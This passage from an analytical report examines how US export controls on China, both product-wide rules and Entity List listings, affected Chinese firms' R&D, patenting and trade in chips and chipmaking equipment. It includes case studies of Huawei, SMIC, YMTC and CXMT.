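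The rule probably reduced Chinese purchases from the United States, but the size of the reduction is unclear from the study. The evidence that other countries did not fill the gap is firmer, since no version of the estimate shows a significant rise in imports from them. Chinese firms did have possible alternatives, because some European members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, had said they would not adopt similar controls on China. But BIS had kept products on the list partly because few others supplied them, so low substitution is to be expected. A control on goods that many countries make could lead to far more substitution.

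### Research spending and patents

The 49.1% rise in R&D spending is the study's best-known result on innovation, but one of its less stable. Among matched firms, the rise shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant, while the synthetic version still gives a significant rise in the amount spent. The rise comes largely from firms that began to report R&D spending. Before 2007, only 32% of firm-years had any. If the extra 3.6% of firms that began reporting it had started at the average level of those already spending, they would account for roughly two-thirds of the estimated increase.

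The source of the R&D figures changed in 2008, when the Chinese statistics bureau moved the questions from its annual survey of industrial firms to a separate survey of innovation. The questions stayed the same, and the move would bias the comparison only if it affected firms differently, for example by improving reporting more among electronics and machinery makers.

Patents in the controlled technologies are the only innovation outcome for which both the share of firms with any and the amount rise in all three versions, though the main estimate for the share is a rise of 1.1 percentage points from a base of 2%. The number of active inventors also rises in all three, but the share of firms with any does not rise significantly in the synthetic version. Patents in other fields rose by 41.6%, so firms were not only trying to recreate the American product. Liu and colleagues read this as adaptation,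 in which a firm that cannot get a component may redesign its product to do without it or switch to a different product. To check whether firms were simply copying foreign inventions, they repeated the estimate with invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, and these also rose. The office should refuse applications that duplicate foreign inventions, so this is reasonable evidence against copying, though a granted patent can still describe something of little use.

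The team reports that private firms drove the innovation response, but the sample contains too few state-owned firms to show much else, with 972 firm-years for them and 70,311 for private firms. Since China's main weapons makers are state-owned, the study largely measures how civilian manufacturers reacted to a rule aimed at the military.

### Whether a product rule creates a market for domestic substitutes

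A product rule can cut off every buyer in China, while a listing cuts off only one, so a product rule may create enough demand for a Chinese firm to develop a replacement. Suppose an engineering company needs ¥20 million to develop a substitute for an American instrument and expects to earn ¥1 million from each customer. It would lose money if its only likely customer were one listed factory, because that factory's competitors could still buy the American original. If a rule cuts off 50 factories, the company can expect to earn ¥50 million. The incentive is weaker when German or Japanese firms sell the same instrument, because the Chinese developer then has to compete with them.

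Liu and colleagues tested this by following the domestic suppliers of firms in their sample. They compared 1,321 suppliers that sold to exposed firms and worked in an industry making a controlled product with 677 that sold to comparison firms and worked in an industry making a dropped product. The exposed suppliers' patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361%, and the share of suppliers with any such application rose by 4.4 percentage points. The increase started from about 0.02 applications per supplier a year, so it comes to fewer than 100 a year across the whole group. The suppliers' R&D spending and total patenting did not change significantly.

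The team identified suppliers from Chinese value-added tax invoices, which are available only from 2014, and assumed that the supplier links from 2014 also existed before the rule. A company that developed a good substitute after 2007 is more likely to appear as a supplier in 2014, while one that tried and failed may not appear. The 361% may therefore reflect the companies that succeeded rather than all those that tried.

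The comparison also has a problem, because companies tend to patent what they make. Lathes are on the controlled list and textile machines are not, so if a lathe maker and a textile machine maker both patent more as Chinese patenting grows, only the lathe maker's count of patents in controlled technologies rises. The exposed suppliers' total patenting did not grow significantly faster than the other group's, which fits this explanation. The year-by-year estimates fit it less well, because the gap opens in 2007 rather than gradually over the preceding years.

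Entity listings can also have this effect. Han and colleagues found more original innovation and higher productivity upstream of sanctioned companies. A single listed company can be large enough to support a domestic supplier, and listing several companies in one industry can have much the same effect as a product rule.

US controls are only part of the reason Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers in the AI chip market since 2022. TrendForce, a market research firm, projects that Chinese suppliers will take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also describes pressure from Beijing. After the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government encouraged companies to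 avoid American devices unless absolutely necessary, and it was reportedly planning a cap on imports. Because a government that wants domestic suppliers can keep its market closed after foreign controls loosen, market shares alone do not show how much of the shift the US controls caused.

### Why R&D rose here and not after listing

Liu and colleagues found that firms did more research after a product rule, while Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in R&D spending after listing. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the shock. After 2007, sales at exposed firms fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, a weakly significant result, and capital fell by 5.7%, with no significant change in profits or employment. These firms had lost access to some inputs but could still pay for research. The listed firms in the MITRE team's study had far larger revenue losses, and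 firms in that position may want to do more research but be unable to afford it. The published results support this explanation but do not settle it, because the firms in the studies differ so much.

The two studies also measure different kinds of change. Much of the 2007 increase comes from manufacturers that had reported no research before. Many of Hayakawa and Yang's exchange-traded companies would already have had research budgets, so fewer of them could start. Firm size does not fully explain the difference, however, because in the 2007 data, firms that already held patents increased their patenting more than firms that did not. A sample of established companies should therefore have shown a larger response on patents.

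The decade may also matter, because Chinese firms had different capabilities, state support and expectations of the United States in 2007 than in 2019. A company that lost one supplier in 2007 had less reason to expect further restrictions than one added to the Entity List during the trade war. Neither dataset contains both kinds of control in the same period, so reanalyzing them cannot separate the effect of the decade from the effect of the type of control.

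The number of firms exposed is another possible explanation, which researchers could test with the 2007 data. If shared demand drives innovation, patenting should rise more for products that hundreds of Chinese firms had imported than for those that only a few had. The published estimates pool all the controlled products, so they don't show whether this happened. The supplier results are also relevant, but the 2014 invoices make them too uncertain to settle the question.

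### Firm-level evidence after October 2022

No published study appears to have applied this design to Chinese firms after the October 2022 rules. One obstacle is that the customs records Liu and colleagues used run only to 2016, and their survey of manufacturers ends in 2013. The other is that BIS brought the 2022 rules into force without first publishing a draft, so there is no set of products that officials proposed to control and then dropped. A researcher could compare chip factories just above and just below a threshold, but only a few companies operate there. BIS has put some of the most important ones, including SMIC and YMTC, on the Entity List, so their results would reflect both the listings and the 2022 rules.

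The closest studies use units of analysis other than the firm. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) draws on six sources, from Chinese policy documents to US patents, and includes an event study of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The event study counts weekly "forks", copies that developers make of a project in order to change it, and compares projects related to large language models with all others around four US policy dates, including 7 October 2022. It infers developers' regions from the hour of their activity. The GitHub records do not identify Chinese companies, let alone those that lost access to chips. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October date, which would have increased interest in language-model projects with or without export controls.

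Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied cross-border patent applications in about 39,000 technology fields. They found significant declines in only a limited number of them, mainly those where the gap between the two countries was narrow and American strength was concentrated. Their data end in 2020 and reflect the combined effect of tariffs, investment restrictions and export controls.

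The available company evidence on the October 2022 rules concerns sellers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Companies affected by the rules increased their research spending and patent filings more than the others did, which CSIS tentatively attributes to demand for AI chips. That demand also gives Chinese chip designers a reason to spend more on research, so a study of the buyers would need to separate its effect from that of the controls.

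## Trade data that compare listings with the October 2022 rules

Customs offices publish exports by product, destination and month, so a researcher can use the same data to estimate the effects of the Huawei and SMIC listings and of the October 2022 rules. But these national statistics do not identify buyers. An American etching machine bound for a listed fab is recorded the same way as one bound for an unlisted fab in the same city. The effects of a countrywide rule are therefore much easier to detect than those of a listing.

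### The Huawei and SMIC listings beside October 2022

Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, covers 672 machinery and electronics products that 36 economies exported to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023. Kazunobu Hayakawa, who also co-wrote the study of research spending at listed firms, counts exports to Hong Kong as exports to China, because more than 90% of the US goods that Hong Kong re-exports go to the mainland. The model is a gravity equation, the standard way to explain how much each pair of countries trades:

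ln(exports of a product from one country to another in a month) = effect of the listing + further effect of October 2022 + fixed effects

The listing terms apply to chips from June 2019, after BIS listed Huawei, and to chipmaking equipment from January 2021, after it listed SMIC. With the fixed effects, the estimate for American equipment measures the change in American equipment sales to China relative to American equipment sales elsewhere, other countries' equipment sales to China, and American sales of other products to China.

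| Exports to China | Change in value after the listing | Further change after October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| US processors | Not significant (Huawei) | −64% |
| US chipmaking equipment | Not significant (SMIC) | −63% |
| Dutch chipmaking equipment | −36% (SMIC) | −61%, then a surge from April 2023 |
| Japanese chipmaking equipment | Not significant (SMIC) | Not significant |

Hayakawa concludes that the October 2022 rules reduced trade more than the listings did, and suggests that restrictions on one company have less effect partly because other Chinese companies then import more. *The Threat of Economic Deglobalization from Cold War 2.0*, an earlier study with Mitsuyo Ando and Fukunari Kimura, likewise found that trade in American equipment did not change significantly after the SMIC listing but fell significantly after October 2022.

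The listings changed what American firms sold, even where the total value held steady. After the SMIC listing, the average price of US equipment sold to China fell by 44% and the number of units rose by 88%, which left the value almost unchanged. Hayakawa reads this as a shift towards cheaper tools for older chips, perhaps with some stockpiling. The listing allowed for this, since licence applications faced a presumption of denial only for items SMIC would need specifically for chips at 10 nanometres and below. After the Huawei listing, American sales of amplifier chips to China fell by about 30%, though the result is only weakly significant. A fall is plausible because phones and network equipment use these chips.

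The 64% fall in processor exports probably overstates the effect of the October 2022 rules, because American processor exports to China had been declining since the middle of 2021. If exports had run at 100 a month from June 2019 to June 2021, fallen steadily to 50 by September 2022 and then stayed there, their average after the rules would be about 45% lower than before, even if the rules had no effect. The fixed effects remove only the part of such a decline that also occurred in other trade. Hayakawa's month-by-month estimates do show lower sales after September 2022 than in that month, so the rules probably had some effect.

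American customs data also miss much of the trade that the chip thresholds targeted, because the chipmaker TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. From September 2022, Taiwan's exports to China under the customs code that Hayakawa uses for graphics processors rose by 26%. Hayakawa attributes the rise to the slower versions that Nvidia designed to stay under the thresholds. Buying those instead would be lawful substitution. The evidence is thin, because the code covers computer parts of all kinds and the rise is only weakly significant.

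### How national totals hide a listing

Suppose Chinese buyers import 100 American machines a year, and one listed firm takes 10 of them. If the listing halves that firm's purchases, national imports fall to 95, a drop of 5%. If unlisted firms buy three of the five lost machines, the drop is 2%. If unlisted firms instead increase their own orders by 6% because they are building new fabs, the total rises to 100.4, although the listed firm still buys half as much as before.

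A country-wide rule might also halve the purchases of every fab it reaches. If those fabs take 60 of the 100 machines, imports fall by 30%. That is six times the fall under the listing, and the whole difference comes from coverage, because both controls halve the purchases of the buyers they reach.

A 5% fall would not be detectable in Hayakawa's data. The standard error of the estimate for American equipment after the SMIC listing is 0.164, so total exports would have had to fall by more than 27% to produce a statistically significant result. Even if SMIC had lost all its purchases, the fall would have been that large only if SMIC had accounted for more than a quarter of China's purchases. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 46%, so if SMIC's share was below 23%, the estimate is consistent with SMIC losing all of its purchases of American equipment or none of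 them.

Officials would also hope to see a result near zero from a well-aimed listing, because the named company loses the goods while ordinary trade continues. Such a result therefore does not show that the listing failed.

Hayakawa finds that Dutch equipment exports fell by 36% after the SMIC listing, but this is weak evidence that the listing had a large effect abroad. By the same arithmetic, if the listing directly caused the whole fall, SMIC must have been buying at least 36% of the equipment that Dutch firms sold to China. In 2020 its listing did not extend to foreign-made goods as Huawei's did, so it restricted only Dutch machines with enough American content to fall under US rules. The estimate's confidence interval also nearly reaches zero, and the Netherlands sells a small number of very expensive machines, so a few delayed deliveries can move its monthly totals.

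### The 2020 foreign direct product rule in Asian trade data

BIS extended Huawei's listing to foreign-made chips in 2020, so the listing could affect exports from Korea and Taiwan as well as the United States. Hayakawa estimates that Korean exports of memory chips to China fell by 39% from September 2020. The value of Taiwan's exports in its main category, which customs offices call "other" integrated circuits, did not change significantly. Their average price rose by 28%, which may have offset a small and statistically uncertain fall in the number of chips.

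For Huawei alone to account for the Korean estimate, it would have had to buy at least 39% of the memory that Korea sold to China. That is a large share for one company, since China has many phone, computer and server makers. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 10% to 58%, and a figure near the low end is more plausible.

Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, find no significant change after September 2020. They follow exports to March 2024 using Korean customs records, whose ten-digit product codes are much more detailed than the six-digit codes in international data. Their model contains only Korean exports, so it compares Korea's sales to China with its sales to other countries. Hayakawa's model also compares Korea with other countries that sell memory to China. Both results would be right if Korean sales to China kept pace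 with Korean sales elsewhere but fell behind those of rival suppliers.

Evidence from Japan suggests that the controls affected Huawei's suppliers. Hayakawa summarises two studies, each written with different co-authors. One found that Japan's exports of phones and wireless network equipment to China fell after the August 2020 tightening. *Supply Chain Decoupling*, written with Ando and Kimura, found that exports of advanced products used in smartphones also fell. Unexpectedly, it also found that Japan's exports of goods for making semiconductors rose significantly after the SMIC listing. One possible explanation is that Chinese chipmakers turned to Japanese suppliers that the listing did not reach. If so, a listing with a foreign direct product rule and one without it could push Japanese trade in opposite directions, and an average of their effects would be of little use.

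Kim and Cho estimate that Korean memory exports to China fell by 31.9% after October 2022, and Hayakawa estimates 31%. The fall came from lower prices per chip, with little change in quantity. Kim and Cho interpret this as a move towards cheaper products to get around the controls. That is hard to accept because the October 2022 chip thresholds covered processing chips and not ordinary memory. BIS first controlled a class of memory chips in December 2024, when it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. Korean exports of discrete devices (simple components such as single diodes) also fell, by 26%, though the rules barely covered them. Weak demand from Chinese electronics makers may explain part of both falls.

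Kim and Cho tried to isolate the controlled goods by matching US control numbers to Korean customs codes, but about 92% of Korea's chip exports to China matched some control number. The matching made the measured fall larger for memory exports and smaller for chip exports overall. Even ten-digit codes do not distinguish restricted chips from permitted ones.

### Equipment from Europe, Japan and Singapore

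If Chinese fabs replaced American tools with tools from other countries, those countries' equipment exports to China should have risen. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) looked for such a rise in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They collected about 25 US measures on semiconductor exports to China and excluded the Entity List additions to focus on rules that apply to all Chinese buyers. This left four waves of measures: a June 2020 rule on military end use, the August 2022 licence requirement for Nvidia's best AI chips, the October 2022 rules, and the revision that took effect in November 2023.

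The data cover 32 product codes and seven exporters from January 2017 to August 2024. Bonnet and colleagues estimated a triple difference, which compares exports of the controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of other semiconductor goods to China.

| Exporter | Chipmaking equipment sold to China | Chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not significant | −21.6% |
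| European Union | +139% | Not significant |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weakly significant) |
| South Korea and Malaysia | Not significant | Not significant |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All six non-US exporters | +66.2% | Not significant |

The 21.6% fall in American chip exports is significant only at the 10% level in this version, and it grows to 36% with a different estimator. Bonnet and colleagues also report that American chip exports to China had been falling since the second half of 2021, before the main controls. They calculate that a 4.3% export tax would have had the same effect as the 21.6% fall, if sales fall by 5% for every 1% rise in price. That tax is an average, and the rules affect chips unevenly, since a chip just above the threshold may be impossible to sell while one just below it faces no barrier.

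Equipment sales from other countries were about $11.5 billion a year higher than their average before the controls. The paper's estimates do not support calling this increase leakage. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so the totals show no lost sales for other countries to have replaced. American firms may have lost sales of advanced tools and gained sales of older ones within the same product codes, but then the size of the restricted trade is unknown.

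Much of the European increase is probably lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese customers who could not get ASML's most advanced machines reportedly bought more of the older models still on sale. No American company sells an equivalent, so these machines cannot have replaced American ones. Japanese firms compete more directly with American makers of deposition and etching tools, so the 65% rise from Japan is better evidence of substitution. The 94% rise from Singapore is ambiguous because American toolmakers such as Applied Materials build machines there, and customs data record a machine's origin, not the factory's owner.

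Chinese demand was growing fast at the same time. China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, and the government had been paying for new fabs through a national investment fund. Bonnet and colleagues could not fully remove this growth from their estimates, because a US rule on a product affects all of China's purchases of it. When they controlled for changes in Chinese demand for each broader product family, the 66.2% rise shrank to about 37%. The smaller rise was still highly significant, but nearly half of the headline figure depends on assumptions about demand.

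Bonnet and colleagues also checked whether goods might be reaching China through Southeast Asia. American exports of the controlled products to the region did not change significantly, while equipment exports from the other countries rose by about a third. Re-routing or new fabs in the region could explain the rise, and they say it is not proof of violations.

### Why the equipment estimates clash

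Hayakawa finds that trade in American equipment fell 63% after October 2022, while Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change. Hayakawa also finds a 61% fall for Dutch equipment, while the European Commission paper finds a 139% rise for the whole EU. Much of the disagreement comes from when the data end and how each model handles Chinese demand.

#### The 2023 surge

Japan published a draft of its own equipment controls on 31 March 2023 and brought them into force on 23 July. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September. Chinese fabs had several months' warning, and sales from both countries jumped in the second quarter. Hayakawa's Dutch data end in August 2023. Using a single term for the whole period after October 2022, the estimated fall in Dutch exports is 29% and statistically insignificant. Adding a separate term from April 2023 gives an estimated fall of 61% for the first six months.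 For the next five months, the two terms combined imply a rise of about 49% over the level before October 2022.

In logarithms, six months at −0.95 and five months at +0.40 average −0.33, almost exactly the single estimate. If the higher level had lasted another year, to August 2024, the average would have been slightly positive. The apparent effect of the US rules on Dutch sales can therefore change from a sharp cut, if the data end in March 2023, to an increase, if they end in August 2024.

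The European Commission paper's month-by-month estimates fit this account, since equipment sales rise strongly only about eight months after a control takes effect. For the October 2022 controls, that is June 2023, shortly before the Japanese and Dutch controls began. The paper estimates a rise of 74% for the November 2023 wave, compared with 28% for October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the difference partly to fears of further Western restrictions. If so, part of the increase is stockpiling in response to the allies' own plans, and it would have happened only because Washington was persuading the allies to follow. That is a different problem from foreign suppliers taking over American sales, and it should fade once the stocks are in place.

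#### Demand in China

Suppose China's demand for equipment doubles and most exporters sell twice as much there, while Dutch sales stay level both in China and elsewhere. Hayakawa's fixed effects remove the growth that all suppliers to China share, so the model shows a Dutch fall of 50%. The European Commission model compares Dutch sales to China with Dutch sales elsewhere, so it shows no change. If Dutch firms had also doubled their sales to China, Hayakawa's model would show no change and the Commission's would show a rise of 100%.

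American equipment sales to China seem to have stayed roughly level while the market grew. Bonnet and colleagues report that American equipment exports to China declined mildly after October 2022 and recovered modestly from the second half of 2023, while European exports surged. American suppliers fell behind their competitors but kept most of their dollar sales, so Hayakawa's 63% should be read as a relative loss. Prices and quantities of American equipment had also swung sharply in the months before October 2022, which makes the starting level unreliable.

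#### Products and estimators

Hayakawa treats one equipment code as controlled, the one for machines that make chips. Bonnet and colleagues treat five as controlled, out of 17 codes that also include vacuum pumps, fans and gas filters. The choice of comparison products seems to matter little, because Bonnet and colleagues found a similar rise in equipment sales from other countries when they added all other traded goods to the comparison.

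The choice of estimator matters more. Hayakawa takes the logarithm of each trade flow and gives a small exporter as much weight as a large one. The main European Commission estimates use Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which works with the values themselves, so large flows have more influence, and keeps months with no sales. Suppose Dutch sales double from $1,000 million to $2,000 million while Malaysian sales stay at $10 million. Total sales almost double, but the average of the two logarithmic changes is equivalent to a rise of only 41%. In the European Commission paper's data, using logarithms reduces the estimated rise in equipment sales from 66% to 23%.

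The two papers also handle listings differently. Bonnet and colleagues do not count Entity List additions as events, but the effects of those additions remain in the trade data. SMIC was listed before the equipment controls and YMTC after them, so the paper includes any drop in sales to China from the SMIC listing in its baseline and attributes any drop from the YMTC listing to the October 2022 rules.

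### Chinese regions

Regional data reduce the dilution problem, because one company can account for most of a province's purchases. In *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a brief from the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), Kim, Oh and Kwon (2024) estimate that China's equipment imports fell by 32.5%. The fall was concentrated in regions with advanced production and foreign-owned fabs such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Korean exports of equipment fell substantially, while Dutch exports rose. An earlier KIEP brief, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023), attributes the Korean fall to Korean tools being complements to American ones. A fab that cannot get the American machine has less use for the Korean one.

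A fall of about a third is hard to reconcile with national imports that nearly doubled in a year. It could be a fall relative to less affected regions, or it could come mostly from the months before the 2023 surge. It does not show that China's total purchases fell over the whole period since October 2022.

The earlier brief reports severe declines in Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui and Hubei, where Chinese firms dominate, and in Shaanxi, Liaoning, Jiangsu and Fujian, where multinationals dominate. If the US rules caused the declines in the second group, the rules were imprecise, because Samsung and SK Hynix were not the companies that worried US officials. Another explanation is the 2022 collapse in memory prices, which gave both companies a reason to postpone new equipment regardless of the rules.

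Comparing Hubei with Anhui would better separate the effect of a listing from that of the country-wide rules. YMTC, a NAND maker based in Hubei, was listed by BIS two months after the October 2022 rules. Anhui is home to CXMT, a DRAM maker that BIS had not listed at the time. Both provinces were subject to the same country-wide rules, so a larger fall in Hubei's equipment imports would be some evidence that the listing had an additional effect. If YMTC accounted for 70% of Hubei's equipment imports and its own imports fell by half, the province's total would fall by 35%, which is large enough to detect. The comparison would still be rough, because NAND and DRAM fabs use different tools and expand at different times.

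### Comparisons between the two instruments

The trade data support one comparison fairly well, because Hayakawa uses the same product, destination and method to estimate the effects of the SMIC listing and the October 2022 rules on trade in American chipmaking equipment. The rules had the larger effect on American trade as a whole. However, the estimate for the rules also includes the effects of listings that BIS made in the following months, including YMTC's, so the comparison is between one listing and a combination of rules and later listings.

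This does not show that listings leak more. If other buyers do not change their purchases, a listing's effect on the company it names is the national change divided by that company's share of imports. A 5% national fall would then mean a 50% loss for a firm with a 10% share and a 25% loss for a firm with a 20% share. None of these studies has data on these shares, and their estimates for listings are too imprecise for this calculation.

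Combining estimates from different papers is no safer, because Hayakawa's result for the SMIC listing and the European Commission's result for product rules use different baselines, end dates and ways of handling demand. The MITRE team's revenue estimate also differs from the trade data because it measures listed companies' sales, not American companies' sales to China.

For suppliers outside the United States, the comparison depends on whether the control covers foreign-made goods. The 2020 rule on Huawei covered them, and it coincided with lower Japanese exports of smartphone-related goods. Japan sold more semiconductor inputs after the SMIC listing, which mostly did not cover foreign-made goods. Comparing either control with the October 2022 rules would therefore measure both how far US jurisdiction extended and the difference between naming a buyer and restricting a product.

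Customs records that name the importer would remove most of these obstacles, because a researcher could track purchases of the same machine by listed fabs, unlisted fabs above the technology threshold and unlisted fabs below it. The study of the 2007 military end-use rule used such records, but those records end before BIS listed Huawei.

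## Chipmakers under different controls: Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT

National trade figures cannot separate listed fabs from unlisted ones, but four Chinese companies are important enough for analysts to follow individually. Huawei designs chips for its own phones, network equipment and AI processors. SMIC manufactures logic chips for other companies, including Huawei. YMTC makes NAND memory and CXMT makes DRAM. The October 2022 rule on advanced fabs, called the facility rule below, covers any of their plants above the technology thresholds, but the listings differ from company to company.

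| | Huawei | SMIC | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the Entity List | May 2019 | December 2020 | December 2022 | Not added by late November 2026 |
| Terms of the listing | Reaches foreign-made chips since 2020 | Presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below; stricter for one Beijing fab since December 2024 | Presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR | None |
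| Latest production reported | Ascend 950 AI processor, which SMIC makes | 7 nm phone chips in 2023, the Ascend 950 in 2026 | Restart of advanced NAND in 2023 | Fifth-generation DRAM since September 2026 |

Much of the evidence on production comes from unnamed industry sources, because SMIC publishes no figures for its most advanced fab. The dates and legal terms are more reliable than the output figures.

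### Huawei

In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Huawei processor, and TSMC manufactured it. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published after Huawei returned to 5G phones in 2023, BIS's stated aim was to punish the company for selling technology to Iran and obstructing the investigation.

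The 2019 listing left Huawei two ways to get advanced chips. American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm made many of their chips abroad, which the rules did not then cover, and kept selling them to Huawei. HiSilicon could also design replacements with American software and have foreign factories produce them on American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that American suppliers were losing sales mainly because Huawei was replacing their chips with its own.

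In May 2020 BIS extended the listing to foreign-made chips that HiSilicon had designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips from abroad, and it built up a huge stock over the next three months. In August BIS widened the rule to cover any chip made with American technology.

Huawei's annual reports put revenue at ¥721 billion in 2018, ¥859 billion in 2019 and ¥891 billion in 2020. Revenue then fell by about 28.5% to ¥637 billion in 2021, and had recovered to ¥862 billion by 2024. The company grew by 19% in 2019, the year of its listing, and shrank only after the 2020 extension had taken full effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, also attributed most of the damage to the rule on foreign-made chips in an October 2022 article republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington. He thought the full effect had taken more than two years to appear.

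The 2021 figure overstates how much production China lost. Huawei was short of chips, so it sold its Honor phone brand and later its Intel-based server business, and the revenue from both moved to other companies. Honor continued to make phones under its new owners. The rest of Huawei's phone business did collapse, from 240 million phones in 2019 to a target of 30 million for 2023. It began to recover in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, which used a 7-nanometre processor designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC.

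The controls did not end licensed trade with Huawei. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for sales to the company, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. These approvals were mostly for less advanced chips. Suppliers may not have made every approved sale, so the $61 billion is an upper limit on what they shipped under those licences.

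Huawei has since moved into manufacturing. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel of the consultancy SemiAnalysis ranked Huawei and its subsidiaries as the third- or fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in the world, and said BIS had left more than half of Huawei's chip plants off the Entity List. A US official told the Financial Times only that the controls focused on advanced chip production. Another person familiar with the situation told the newspaper that some of the plants were not yet operating, so it was unclear whether they would make advanced chips. Patel objected that a chipmaker buys most of its tools before it produces anything, so controls imposed after advanced chips appear come too late to stop the purchases.

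The Affiliates Rule would close part of this gap if its suspension ended. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule depends on ownership. The rule would add together the stakes of several listed companies, but it would not cover a plant that Huawei directed through board seats or management rights if listed companies owned less than half of the shares.

More recently, BIS tightened controls on chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers, an arrangement that front companies linked to Huawei had used. Its rule of 19 November 2026 gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls below the control thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

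### SMIC

When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. Few tools meet that description. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90% of the equipment for one generation can sometimes be reused for the next. If a 7-nanometre line needs 100 types of tool and 90 of them also work at 14 nanometres, the presumption of denial covers only the other 10.

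The listing also did not cover some of the machines that American toolmakers build in Singapore and Malaysia, which CSIS found needed no licence. Where a licence was necessary, officials usually granted it at first. They approved 188 licences for SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, in the same six months that the Huawei figures cover. SMIC's revenue in 2020 was only about $3.9 billion, so it must have bought far less than the approved total.

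The listing clearly covered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. But only ASML sells complete EUV machines, and it was the Dutch government that kept them out of China. SMIC could use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. These print coarser patterns, so a chipmaker has to build up fine features through repeated exposure and etching. TSMC had already mass-produced 7-nanometre chips this way by 2018.

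SMIC was selling 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, possibly a year earlier. Its first 7-nanometre chips were simple ones for mining cryptocurrency. The improved process used to make the Mate 60 Pro's chip had been in development since at least early 2020, which means much of the work came before the facility rule.

That rule aimed to push SMIC back to an older generation by cutting off tools, parts and servicing for its two advanced fabs in Shanghai, but output grew. One fab's capacity rose from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to 15,000 by the end of 2020. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips.) By autumn 2023 the two fabs together could process about 35,000 wafers a month, a third of them for 7-nanometre chips, according to one of CSIS's industry sources.

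By a rough calculation, a third of 35,000 wafers a month would give Huawei about 38 million working phone processors a year. This uses CSIS's assumption of 550 processors per wafer and its sources' estimate of the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 50%. Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, which would take about 18,000 wafers a month. SMIC cannot use the wafers it needs for phones to make Huawei's AI processors. The controls could therefore limit how many chips SMIC made even though they had not stopped production. Greg Allen of CSIS, who wrote the paper on the Mate 60 Pro, said in the discussion with Patel that SMIC was still short of equipment for 7-nanometre production in December 2024.

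BIS revised SMIC's terms that month, but Patel thought the change was small. The revision imposed a presumption of denial on SMIC's original Beijing fab and left the terms for most other sites unchanged. Plants that SMIC had opened since 2022 faced only the end-use rules, because the company said they made chips at 28 nanometres and above.

By late 2026 SMIC was making Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who put the yield from this approach at about 40%, against a usual 80%. At those yields, SMIC would need two wafers to get as many working chips of the same size as a rival gets from one. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

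Chinese fabs are still buying DUV machines in large numbers. The same article estimates that they have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported roughly 90 immersion systems, the more advanced type of DUV machine, in each of 2024 and 2025, which fits that estimate. SMIC's share of these machines is unknown. China's own toolmakers can produce only about five DUV machines a year, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

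The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by pressing allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign machines itself. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate version singles out Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. It would also require licences, which would normally be refused, for repairs and software updates at designated plants. Servicing matters more to a chipmaker that relies on repeated exposures, because the extra passes wear the machines faster and small alignment errors accumulate. In early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

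### Loose licensing or badly designed rules

Douglas Fuller, a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, calls SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 Pro a direct result of loose licensing after the October 2022 rules (Fuller 2023). A source close to American toolmakers told him that BIS was widely approving equipment with little regard for its own technical standards. Sales to China by Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, fell for nearly three quarters after the rules and then surged in the third quarter of 2023.

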